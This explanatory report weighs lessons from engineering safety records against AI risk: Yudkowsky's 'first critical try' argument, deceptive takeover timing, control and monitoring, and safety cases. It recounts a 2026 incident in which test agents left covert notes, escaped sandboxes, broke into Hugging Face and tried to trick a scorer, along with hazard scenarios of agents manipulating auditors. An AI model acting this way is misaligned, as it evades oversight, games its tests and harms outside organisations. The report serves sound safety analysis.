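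Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour and that each answer takes 30 seconds. Nine assistants can keep up if the requests are evenly spaced. If all 1,000 requests arrive within the same five minutes, the company needs 100 assistants to answer them in that time. Testing one car at a dark traffic light would not reveal this problem. Koopman also wants companies to plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before they have been through one.

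### Floods and road works

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of such floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and calls this restriction an interim remedy, because Waymo was still developing a permanent one. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so cars could have had this weakness for four years before the accident that prompted the recall.

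If Waymo restricts where its cars drive, the software doesn't have to handle every kind of flood, but Waymo has to predict where floods will happen. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

The cars' handling of road works proved harder to correct. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, five times on one day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, updated the software and resumed the rides in the summer.

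On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. Kelety (2026) gives these dates in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else.

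To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. It can test the first two directly. The third category is open-ended, so the department will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

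## Advanced AI since 2022: the argument from the engineering record

After its cars drove into a closed construction zone, Waymo could take them off the freeways and change the software. Airliners became safe in much the same way, as people survived unforeseen failures and corrected the causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this method will not work for AI systems far more capable than people, because people would not survive the first serious failure.

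He made the argument in 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both works concern alignment, the task of giving an AI system goals that people can live with. The first critical try is the first use of an AI system in which a failure of alignment could not be recovered from. The argument runs roughly like this:

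1. Large, new systems have had failure modes that their designers had not listed.
2. Engineers removed many of these only after something had failed in service.
3. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI could kill or disempower everyone, so nobody could correct the mistake.
4. Developers can safely test only AI systems too weak to do this, and the results may not carry over to stronger ones.
5. So the first critical try will probably fail.

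Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. With unlimited retries, he wrote, people would work out which ideas succeed within about a hundred years.

The history of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants supports the first two premises. The next two are predictions about AI. Even if all four are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because an unlisted failure mode may be harmless or may never occur.

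### Space probes, reactors and computer security

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they compare alignment to three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond. A computer's defences must withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for odd cases the designers overlooked.

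Mars Observer is one of two lost spacecraft that illustrate Yudkowsky's point. NASA lost contact with the $813 million probe in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the probe prepared to fire its engine. No test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of vacuum and weightlessness.

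Engineers could correct mistakes in the Viking 1 lander's software by sending new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update meant to maintain its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another. This matters for AI because people often propose to make it safe with some means of correcting it later, and that means of correction can have unlisted failure modes too.

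People remember these cases because they failed, so they are little evidence of how often first attempts fail. In the launch records that Benjamin and colleagues used, new rockets failed more than a quarter of the time. That rate would be terrible for anything that could kill everyone, but a new rocket was still more likely to work than to fail.

Yudkowsky answers that rocket engineers understand physics far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI system. Nobody can predict how a large language model will behave by reading its billions of learned numbers. This lack of understanding is a good reason to expect a higher failure rate. But the claim "probably fail" then rests on how little people know about AI, and the engineering record supports only the weaker claim that the risk is substantial.

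Kraus adds that comparisons can be made in either direction. Nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, for example, while today's AI systems developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

### Must an unknown failure be catastrophic?

The Shuttle's flight software had hundreds of undiscovered faults, but none ever destroyed a Shuttle. The danger from unknown failures therefore depends heavily on what share of them are unrecoverable.

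Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has ten unlisted failure modes, that each has a 10 per cent chance of appearing during the first critical try, and that a fraction $c$ of such failures is unrecoverable. The chance of at least one unrecoverable failure is

$$1-(1-0.1c)^{10}$$

If one failure in 100 is unrecoverable, the chance is about 1 per cent. If half of them are, it is 40 per cent.

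For aircraft, engineers can estimate something like $c$ from incidents in service, and they lower it by designing aircraft to survive the failure of any one part. There is no comparable record of incidents for AI systems able to take over the world. Yudkowsky accepts that people could survive some mistakes with such a system. He still thinks a severe mistake is likely, mainly because he expects a misaligned AI to act on purpose.

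### Accidents and opponents

In an accidental failure, nothing in the system is working towards the harm. A fatigue crack, for example, grows in the same way whether or not an inspector is looking. A goal-directed failure results from the system's own planning, and the system will get round safeguards that block its goal. This does not require the AI to have feelings. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in the sense that the chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps as if it wanted to win.

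This changes the arithmetic of safety. Suppose a safeguard stops all but one in a million possible attacks. A single random event has a one in a million chance of getting through. An AI system that can try a million random attacks in private has a better than even chance of finding one that works:

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

An AI system trying to get past its safeguards would need fewer tries if it learned from its near misses. Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards is also much less reassuring against such a system. At Bhopal, three safeguards were out of action at the same time for weeks, and an opponent could wait for such a period.

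Test results also become harder to interpret. Suppose a misaligned AI would attempt a takeover once its chance of success reached 80 per cent, but not before. The first version has a 5 per cent chance, and each new version adds five percentage points. The first 15 versions would behave perfectly, and the sixteenth would attempt a takeover. Yet the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a method with $n$ successes behind it, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, would give the sixteenth a 94 per cent chance of behaving well.

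This is an extreme case, since it assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly and never makes a mistake. A real system might attempt a takeover too early and fail, which would give people something to study. Its plan would also be untested, so it could fail for reasons the AI had not foreseen. These possibilities are only modestly reassuring, because the AI could choose when to act, and a later system could try again.

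Computer security is a better guide to opponents than records of worn-out pumps and cracked wings, which contain almost no evidence about them. Attackers and researchers regularly find faults, such as Spectre, that years of ordinary use had not revealed. The victims of most attacks, however, recover and repair the fault. Neither the security record nor the mechanical one can show whether an AI system will have goals that conflict with people's.

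Yudkowsky and Soares expect such goals partly because of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet it produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check its progress or designed clever tests. Some misaligned systems might also be unreliable without pursuing any plan against people. Their failures would be more like ordinary accidents, which developers would have a much better chance of surviving and correcting.

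### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to "AGI Ruin", he complains that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky denies holding that view, and "AGI Ruin" says that weaker systems will provide all sorts of information. The two men disagree instead about whether people will learn enough beforehand.

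Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by studying deception in systems that are not yet dangerous. He argues that developers can keep training an AI as its abilities gradually increase, so alignment doesn't have to hold through one drastic jump in ability. Training also rewards impressive performance, which should weed out systems that hide what they can do. And AI systems may speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, because checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it.

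Christiano also concedes that powerful AI could well take control abruptly and permanently, and that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures will not force them to solve it in time. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* emphasises his expectation that progress will be gradual and fairly predictable, with each advance in wide use before the next one arrives.

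In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks the phrase "first critical try" combines separate worries. He points out that the first sip from any bottle of water is in a sense a critical try, since a drinker killed by poison could not learn from it, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. He adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, for which engineers learned enough from similar but safer situations.

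The Apollo example is fair. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, Apollo 10 rehearsed the mission down to about 15 kilometres above the Moon's surface. During the real descent, a radar connection overloaded the guidance computer and set off alarms. The rehearsal had missed this problem, but general precautions handled it. The computer dropped its less important tasks and the landing went ahead.

But NASA knew how the rehearsal differed from the landing, and testing did not change how the Moon behaved. Carlsmith recognises that an AI might work against the tests, but he does not try to settle how much people could then learn from them.

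*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* restates the optimistic case using recent OpenAI models. It argues that alignment methods only had to carry over from one version to the next, not from GPT-3 straight to the far more capable GPT-5.4, and that the sharp jump in ability Yudkowsky expected has not happened so far. One commenter replies that danger can jump even if ability rises smoothly, because a model only slightly better than the last might be the first that can fool its tests. Another points out that developers' checks partly depend on models being too weak to hide their misalignment, so the checks provide weaker evidence as models improve.

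The engineering record supports both sides. Airliners became safe partly because their designs changed slowly, so small steps do help. But the cabin tests on the Comet and the Boeing 737 were misleading because they differed from real service in ways that had seemed unimportant. With AI, the most worrying difference between testing and real use is whether the system could get away with misbehaving, and developers cannot safely reproduce that in a test. Yudkowsky compares such testing to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion.

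### What a reliability engineer would ask for

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, now at OpenAI, wrote that people worried about AI catastrophe were making a foolish mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. He later called for detailed specifications of what an AI system should do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes spent several years at a firm that built equipment such as guidance systems for nuclear missiles, although he did not work on those projects.

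Byrnes describes how his colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, and could explain how its performance followed from the properties of its parts. They then heated it, shook it and spun it, and compared the measurements with their predictions. Passing was not enough, because an unexpected measurement could reveal something missing from their model. One of their components worked on the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere, even though they could not test it there first.

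He does not see how anyone could do the same for an AI that founds and runs companies. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for how Jeff Bezos should run Amazon's cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI is valuable in this role because it can do things nobody has specified.

One objection is that developers only need to list what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AI told to obey the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI can reliably obey the spirit of the list, the list could just as well be one line, "Don't do bad things."

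This argument is convincing for vague prohibitions but less so for physical ones. One of his readers suggests a switch that cuts the power to a data centre, which engineers could analyse thoroughly without understanding the AI inside. Another recommends Leveson's method of identifying dangerous states and designing the system to stay out of them. Such measures can work as long as the AI stays in that data centre, but they do not help predict how an AI will behave once it is connected to the internet and running a company.

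A system without a complete specification can still perform well, as Waymo's cars seem to. But Waymo could correct the mistakes its cars made on the road, and people would not be able to do the same after a failed critical try with advanced AI.

Byrnes still calls the old practices "the bare minimum" for getting a new system to work the first time. He thinks a specification for an AGI would probably have to describe the AGI's motivation, but admits that he does not know how to write one.

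He also thinks gradual progress doesn't answer his argument. If people feared that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, he says, they would learn little by first testing one a tenth as powerful. Physicists on the Manhattan Project did worry about this, and they ruled it out by calculation. They had a theory that covered the full-sized bomb, and there is no comparable theory for AI.

### Slow deployment

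In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the view of AI behind Yudkowsky's argument. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

They accept that testing misses failures. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors having already recognised the illness.

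Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, partly because of failures like this. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. Regulators can also respond to trouble, as they did by introducing curbs on automated trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. On catastrophic risks, Narayanan says in a slide summary, "We have work to do but we're on track."

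This fits what happened with aircraft and self-driving cars. It fits AI companies less well, because they can use a new model without waiting for hospitals or regulators. According to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, developers already use AI heavily in their own research. A misaligned system could do serious harm inside the company that built it before anyone else had adopted it. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during their developers' own tests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

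The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a further essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in May 2026. According to a summary by the writer Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, they oppose extraordinary measures because these restrict people over harms that have not yet happened, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means taking many smaller steps that help society withstand and recover from harm.

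The engineering record does not support their position on anticipated harms. Regulators require the manufacturer of a new airliner to show that it is safe before it enters service. But the record does support resilience where recovery is possible, and drastic restrictions would have real drawbacks if AI turned out to be as ordinary as they expect.

### Keeping a way back

Airbus could undo the A320 update because it had an earlier version of the software that worked and airlines could ground an aircraft for a few hours. A developer can likewise withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but not stolen copies or copies it has published for anyone to download. Even without such copies, hospitals or power companies may come to depend on a model so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off.

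People also have to notice the failure in time. Airbus acted quickly, four weeks after the JetBlue incident. In four weeks, a harmful program that copies itself from computer to computer would have 16 times as many copies if the number doubled every week, and about 268 million times as many if it doubled every day.

For Carlsmith, a critical try becomes possible once AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried, because people then depend on the systems choosing not to. He hopes to prevent any single system from ever reaching that position. Kraus suggests some practical steps, such as better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and using cheap AI models to watch more powerful ones for signs of malice. But several systems together might still be able to take over, and Carlsmith considers how people might prevent that too:

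| Who could take over | Prospects for preventing this |
|---|---|
| One system on its own | Possible if everyone else stays strong enough to resist it |
| Several systems working together | Harder, because people may need powerful AI systems to restrain other ones, though it may help to stop them communicating |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Harder still, because stopping them communicating is not enough |
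| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with one before the next acts |

The third row describes something close to a common-cause failure. Copies of one AI model share its design faults, and a war or natural disaster could give many systems an opportunity at once. The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI agents suggested that models from different companies may also be less independent than they look.

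That experiment concerned programming mistakes, so it is not evidence of how often different AI systems would turn against people at the same time. But the FAA requires manufacturers to show that failures are independent before relying on that independence, and anyone who relies on one AI system to restrain another should have to show the same about those systems.

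## Safety engineering at AI developers since 2023

Unlike aircraft manufacturers, AI developers do not need a regulator's approval to start using a new model. Since 2023 the largest developers have written their own safety rules. Researchers have proposed methods from older industries, including numerical risk limits, probabilistic risk assessment, hazard analysis and safety cases. Each method depends on people listing what could go wrong, and several serious incidents in 2026 provided the first evidence of how complete those lists were.

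### Risk limits

Developers' rules mostly use capability thresholds. If tests show that a model is too good at something dangerous, such as cyberattacks, the developer must add safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that it is unclear whether such thresholds keep the risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) acceptably low. They propose starting from a limit on the probability and severity of harm, as aviation does.

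The company or a regulator first chooses the limit. Analysts then model how an AI system could lead to the harm and work out the capability threshold, which is how capable the system would have to be to exceed the limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten criminal groups a year try to shut down a power grid, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of success without AI. If the limit is one extra shutdown in 100 years, the AI system may raise each group's chance by at most

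$$\frac{0.01}{10} = 0.001$$

which would double it. The company must then decide which test score corresponds to a doubling. If 100 groups are trying instead of ten, the AI system may raise each group's chance by only a tenth.

Nobody knows these inputs well. The British officials who assumed that an airliner has 100 catastrophic failure conditions were also guessing, but they could later check their guess against the accident record. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the thresholds. They also warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to keep their risk estimates low.

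In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to say at what point severe risks would become intolerable, but they were allowed to define that point by capabilities instead of probabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a risk limit would also need a probability. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a probability that one of its models will cause a catastrophe, or an estimate of how much risk its analysis has missed.

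Capability thresholds share a weakness with the "maximum credible accident" of early reactor licensing, because developers test only for dangers they have already chosen to consider. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI planned separate work to find new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns".

### Estimates in powers of ten

Engineers can calculate how reliable a power grid is from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method does not work for AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and retraining can change how it makes decisions. The system may also find and exploit failure modes that its designers never thought of.

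Their version of the method has three parts:

- Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the areas of society it could affect, and ask how each could lead to harm.
- They trace the chain of events from the system to the harm, working both forwards and backwards.
- They split each scenario into steps, place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions.

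A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The broad probability bands are sensible, but the uncertainty grows quickly when they are multiplied. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability between one in 100 and one in 10, given that the previous steps have happened. The probability of the catastrophe is then between one in a million and one in 1,000, so assessors can't tell whether the system meets a limit of one in 100,000. Rasmussen's team gave a much narrower range for reactors, but reviewers thought it greatly understated the uncertainty.

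Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample margin for unforeseen risks. Benjamin and colleagues could estimate such a margin for rockets because thousands had flown and hundreds had failed. No AI catastrophes have occurred, so there is no similar record for estimating a margin or checking whether assessors have chosen the right bands.

### Hazard analysis of an AI agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius tried STPA, Leveson's method of asking how each command in a system could become dangerous.

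His example was an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) at an imaginary AI company. The agent helps with research and can read secret code and browse the web, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. A weaker AI model and a human auditor check its work.

Mylius first listed six possible losses, such as theft of the code, and used a list of 18 hazards that could cause them. He then drew a diagram of who or what controls the agent and asked how each command could go wrong. Finally, he looked for causes:

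| Action | How it could go wrong | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The security team shuts the agent down | It acts too late | Managers want urgent research finished first |
| Software wipes the agent's memory between tasks | Some of the memory survives | The software has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is empty |
| The auditor reviews suspicious work | The auditor approves something malicious | The agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it |
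| The agent requests files | It uses them to keep notes that survive the wipe | Reviewers do not look for this pattern |

Several of these causes were not explicit in an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same scenario, which was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found them too. He worked from a published description, so he recommends a trial on a real system with its developers' help.

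Google has tried STPA on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but the judgment was made in hindsight, like Suokas and Pyy's estimates for chemical plants.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

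- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might try, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause one but would not.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. This is for systems much more powerful than today's.

To build a safety case, developers start with the claim that the system is safe to use in a certain setting. They break this claim into smaller ones, for instance that a particular loss will not happen because they have prevented every hazard that could cause it. They continue until they can support each of the smallest claims with tests or other evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a control argument, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

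A simple inability argument might consist of three claims. First, anyone using the model for a serious cyberattack would need its help with at least one of several tasks. Second, the model failed all of those tasks in tests. Third, the tests showed the best the model can do. The first claim is wrong if the testers left a task off the list, and the third is wrong if the model deliberately does badly in tests.

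Anthropic's *Safety cases* (2024) considers what developers could do when they can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The hypothetical model might also be able to hide its abilities and undermine monitoring. Its developers would have to argue instead that they can control it or that it is trustworthy.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. Development includes training, so a check just before release would not be enough.

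Anthropic says its Risk Reports will describe how it checks a sample of training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave. The check aims to find conflicts that Claude can detect, so it may miss any that Claude overlooks. Anthropic's immediate goal is to cover its main models, and it intends to include internal models used for evaluation later. An internal OpenAI model caused most of the damage in the best-documented incident of 2026.

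### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given most or all of them tasks from ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

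OpenAI describes these events in its technical report of August 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents that cannot complete their tasks probe the shared service and begin leaving notes there for other agents |
| By 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access around this time |
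| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are exchanging messages, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under heavy use, and staff discover that agents have taken control of it |
| 7 July | Testing resumes after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
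| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible |

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' actions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026). Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

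This was a goal-directed failure, because the agents worked around the safeguards, but their goal was to pass a test. Many of their tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The sandboxes were separate in the same sense as the two pumps that shared a power supply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, about one will escape. If they can, the chance that at least one finds a way is

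$$1-(0.999)^{1{,}200} \approx 70\%$$

and all 1,200 can then use it. The expected number of escapes rises from 1.2 to about 840. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours.

### Which failures were on a list?

Most of the failures in this incident were already known to somebody. OpenAI had studied cheating by AI models for about a decade, and its network controls were partly meant to prevent unauthorised connections. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists breaking out of sandboxes among its examples of agents overstepping their bounds.

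Mylius came closest to predicting what happened in OpenAI's test. One of his 18 hazards was that an agent "creates unauthorized communication channels", and two of his scenarios involved notes hidden in files and a team that was slow to shut an agent down. But a list of 18 hazards and many scenarios is likely to match some later event. He also imagined an agent leaving notes for itself, whereas OpenAI's agents left them for each other. He blamed commercial pressure for the slow shutdown, but OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff let the test continue.

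The specific flaws in the shared service were new to OpenAI, though any security engineer would expect such software to have some. The best candidate for an unlisted failure mode is the coordination between agents in separate tests, which OpenAI calls "unexpected". However, an internal team had seen this coordination by late May. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance in early July, so the warning failed to reach the people who needed it, as at Three Mile Island.

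OpenAI reported a clearer case of unlisted failures in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model trained for long tasks, which a limited group of staff was using, failed in new ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This supports Christiano's expectation that developers can learn from failures while they are still recoverable.

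According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar cases at Anthropic in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Misconfigured equipment is a familiar failure mode, as with the shut valves at Three Mile Island.

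### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has restricted internet access across its research computers and put two separate layers of network protection around high-risk work. It has also expanded its automatic monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. If the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

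The 30-minute rule may be the most important change because staff now need a good reason to continue a test, rather than to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

The agents still tended to misuse the shared service after it was repaired. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful results, and OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards by going outside the bounds of their tasks. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The agents that set up the message board on 8 July had been trained while the earlier board was in use. An unnoticed failure during training can therefore make later failures more likely.

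In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It used the pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

### Outside investigators

Greenblatt and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' work. They took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They could not investigate the message boards in May, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies.

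This was much more access than outsiders usually get, but much less than air accident investigators have. If investigators had examined only the Aloha Airlines 737's last week of service, they would not have discovered what was wrong with the glue. OpenAI could also remove passages from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

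The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records. According to comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. The comments quote a passage from the full report in which an AI analyst failed to make clear that one agent's action was plainly malicious. The same problem could arise if AI took over part of hazard analysis, as Mylius suggests it could.

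METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. A shared log could also provide the missing estimate of how likely unlisted types of failure are. If the log contained 200 incidents and 30 were each the only one of its type, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is of a new type would be 15 per cent. The estimate would be rough, because companies can log only the incidents they notice and each new model may fail differently.

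### Laws and pledges

The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, including reporting serious incidents, and a code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has released. It applies them to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model could get around human oversight. The model behind most of the July attack was internal, and how far the framework covers such models depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets "some cases".

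US states have begun to set their own rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, names California, New York and, most recently, Illinois (SB 315). In September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

Outside audits still depend largely on the companies' consent. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. That month Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Unlike investigators who arrive after an accident, embedded evaluators could notice something like the May message board while it was still growing. But these commitments are voluntary, unlike FAA approval for aircraft manufacturers,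 and a company can withdraw from them.

### Designs that keep changing

AI developers can gain operating experience much faster than aircraft manufacturers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But if 1,200 agents each ran for a week without a serious failure, the 3/T rule would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 67,000 hours. The true limit would be weaker because agents that share a service or a message board do not fail independently.

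Developers also replace their models far more often than airlines replace their aircraft, so each model has less time to build up a record. On 19 July, another internal OpenAI model used material left over from the earlier intrusions to regain control of the shared service. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra, its next model, but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. This difference is a fair reason not to assume that Astra would do the same. But by Downer's reasoning about reactors, it would also mean that safe operation of the other model was no evidence that Astra is safe.
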